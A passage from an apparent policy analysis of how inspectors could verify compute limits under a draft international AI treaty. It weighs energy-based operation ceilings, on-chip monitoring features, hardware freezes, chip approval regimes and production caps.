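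Energy use also sets an upper limit on the number of operations, but that limit depends on the chip and the number format. The table shows the most operations each chip could perform with one megawatt-hour, calculated from its peak rate and maximum power draw and ignoring cooling.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | – | – |
| H100 | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²² | – |
| B300 | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²² |

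If inspectors don't know the number format, the ceiling for an H100 is uncertain by a factor of two and the ceiling for a B300 by a factor of six. On H100s, one megawatt-hour is just enough to reach the 10²² operations at which MIRI's draft starts to require monitoring. On B300s, the same energy could be enough for nearly four times as many operations.

### Features that engineers must add in advance

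Inspectors could learn more from features inside the chip than from outside sensors, but engineers have to design those features before the chip ships. One practitioner estimates changing the chip itself takes more than two years. Adding a small processor to the circuit board could take a few months, and new firmware realistically takes one or two months. NVIDIA plans to release Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028. If engineers started changing the silicon in December 2026, they would probably miss the first Feynman chips. Firmware changes could still reach most Rubin chips.

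The board processor could record the weights a chip loads. A chip that runs finished models loads the same few sets repeatedly, while a chip used for training keeps loading new ones.

Firmware could also use existing circuits. Ansari notes that H100s have counters for operations, link traffic and power, and that a licence could set a maximum for each count. This is the cheapest option, but engineers built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest design against a determined opponent. The counters would also have to recognise each new number format, or they would miss any work done in it.

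Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a government willing to cheat in secret. They think retrofitting existing chips could then take another one or two years, if authorities already know where the chips are. NVIDIA would release several generations of chips in that time. A design ready for one generation might need changes for the next, because features that control a chip's essential circuits depend on how those circuits are laid out.

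### Holding the hardware still

Inspectors would have an easier job if chips stopped changing. MIRI's draft agreement would prevent much of that change by restricting research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips, and into better ways of manufacturing them. Scher and colleagues worry that efficient chips are easier to hide because they use less electricity for the same work. At peak rates, 10²⁴ operations take 98 megawatt-hours on H100s in FP8 and 26 on B300s in FP4, though measured FP4 training speeds imply a much smaller saving. The restriction on manufacturing research protects inspectors' ability to track new chips, which depends on only a few factories being able to make them. A simpler process could let more factories do so.

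The draft also lets its technical body restrict how chips run at monitored sites. The body could limit numerical precision to separate AI from other work. A weather centre, for example, might be allowed to use only FP64. On an H200, that would cut the peak rate from 1,979 trillion operations a second to 67 trillion, making secret training about 30 times slower. Under such a rule, Rubin would lose its emulated FP64 mode and do matrix work at half the H200's rate, so the older H200 would suit the weather centre better. The limit would work only if the operator could not switch the other formats back on.

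Limits on the links between chips are meant to allow inference but not training, which needed far more communication with the methods of 2025. But inference on large mixture-of-experts models can also need a lot of communication. In the earlier Kimi K3 example, each chip exchanged about 1 GB of data to generate one token for each of its 64 users. The draft treats separate servers as one cluster if the link between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second. At that speed, exchanging the data would take a third of a second, so each user would get at most three tokens a second. Smaller models that fit in one server would be unaffected. The technical body could also cap a chip's arithmetic rate or memory bandwidth.

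Finally, the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could cap yearly chip production. The cap would allow countries to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but prevent them from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. If 9% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents failed each year, replacing them would take 1.35 million. At the recent growth rate, companies would add more than 20 million in the first year. The choice of unit matters here too, because replacing each failed H100 with one B300 would keep the number of chips constant but provide 2.5 times the FP8 computing power. To stop owners from keeping chips that they report as broken, the draft counts every chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

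### What a freeze would do to old chips

Old chips lose value mainly because better ones replace them. Under a full hardware freeze, an H100 would fall no further behind, so its owner would have little reason to replace it before it failed. But the B200 would keep its existing advantage, so some owners would still replace H100s where the same power would be worth more running newer chips.

Rents could still rise or fall, because a production cap would make chips scarcer but a ban on large training runs would remove some of the biggest customers. Demand would probably be strongest for chips that serve existing models well, which depends more on memory and fast links than on peak arithmetic speed.

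A hardware freeze would help inspectors by keeping their emulators and sensor recordings valid for years, but it would delay the built-in features they want, such as locks. If factories only replaced the 9% of chips that failed each year, and every replacement had a lock, it would take about seven years for half the stock to have one. Hidden chips would also keep their relative value, so a violator's hardware would not fall behind.

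### Objections to a freeze

How much efficiency a hardware freeze gives up depends on the work. In FP8, a B300's peak rate per watt is only about 26% higher than an H100's. For serving large models to many users, NVIDIA reports that its GB300 systems do up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as H200s. A freeze that started in the Hopper era would have given up most of that gain, and one that started now would give up any gains that come after Rubin. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry, and consider them justified by the danger of superintelligence. Someone who only wants to verify more modest rules has much less reason to accept those costs.

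The freeze also gives countries a reason to cheat. Rubin's FP8 rate is 3.5 times the B300's, so a country that secretly developed even one more generation could gain a large advantage over countries that comply. A country whose own chips are behind might see the freeze as a way to keep it behind. The draft reduces this concern by presuming approval for chip sales between members, so China could buy American designs. It would still need to specify whether Chinese engineers may improve their chips until they match NVIDIA's.

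Enforcing a ban on chip design would also be hard. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, while the main chip and equipment companies have about a million employees. Only a few thousand of those employees may be crucial, and the paper suggests watching companies instead of individuals. Engineers can design a chip on ordinary computers, and Moonshot has reported that its K3 model designed a small one in two days. No sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced processors, so progress in one could carry over to the other. Secretly producing large numbers of chips is much harder than designing them, so factories are the better place to enforce the rule.

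Software would keep changing even if chips did not. New kernels can more than double a chip's speed, and a software update can change its rounding enough to make an exact check fail. A freeze that protected every inspection method would have to cover software too, which would block security fixes and ordinary improvements.

### Revising the rules instead

An agreement could instead allow chips to change, and update its definitions and inspection methods to match. MIRI's draft assigns these updates to the technical body, and either the United States or China can veto them. The draft's emergency procedure can change training limits and the cluster cap, but not the methods of monitoring chips.

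The draft has a different safeguard for monitoring. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance about some hardware, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it is off. An agreement could use this rule to approve new chips, keeping each design off until inspectors had an emulator for it, had recalibrated their sensors and had tested its built-in features. This would give chipmakers a reason to supply samples and documentation before launch. The first models trained on Blackwell appeared about a year after the chips did, so early access might let inspectors finish much of this work before a new chip came into heavy use.

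For verification alone, approval looks better than a freeze. It would delay each generation instead of stopping progress, and would push chipmakers to make their products easier to inspect. But a government could veto approval to hold back a rival's chips, and customers would press inspectors to approve new chips too soon. Approval also wouldn't address MIRI's concern that more efficient chips are easier to hide.

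How urgently governments need either policy depends on what they could undo later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates the ways in which governments could lose their ability to restrain AI:

| Development | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|
| Operators learn to defeat chip monitoring | Reversible |
| Governments refuse international inspection | Reversible |
| Governments lose track of existing or new chips | Difficult |
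| Training across many small sites becomes practical | Difficult |
| Training algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

Barnett does not rate changes in chip design or number formats, but they seem to fall into more than one of these groups. Inspectors can recalibrate a sensor or write a new emulator after a chip appears, so they can fix a gap in monitoring if they know where the chips are. Recovering chips that have spread to unknown owners is much harder, and nobody can make engineers forget a more efficient design. Governments that want to keep their options open therefore have more reason to track each generation of chips as it leaves the factory than to prevent the design of the next. Until inspectors can monitor the new chips, the remaining option is to power chips down, which Barnett treats as a last resort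 because it gives up the economic benefits of running existing models.
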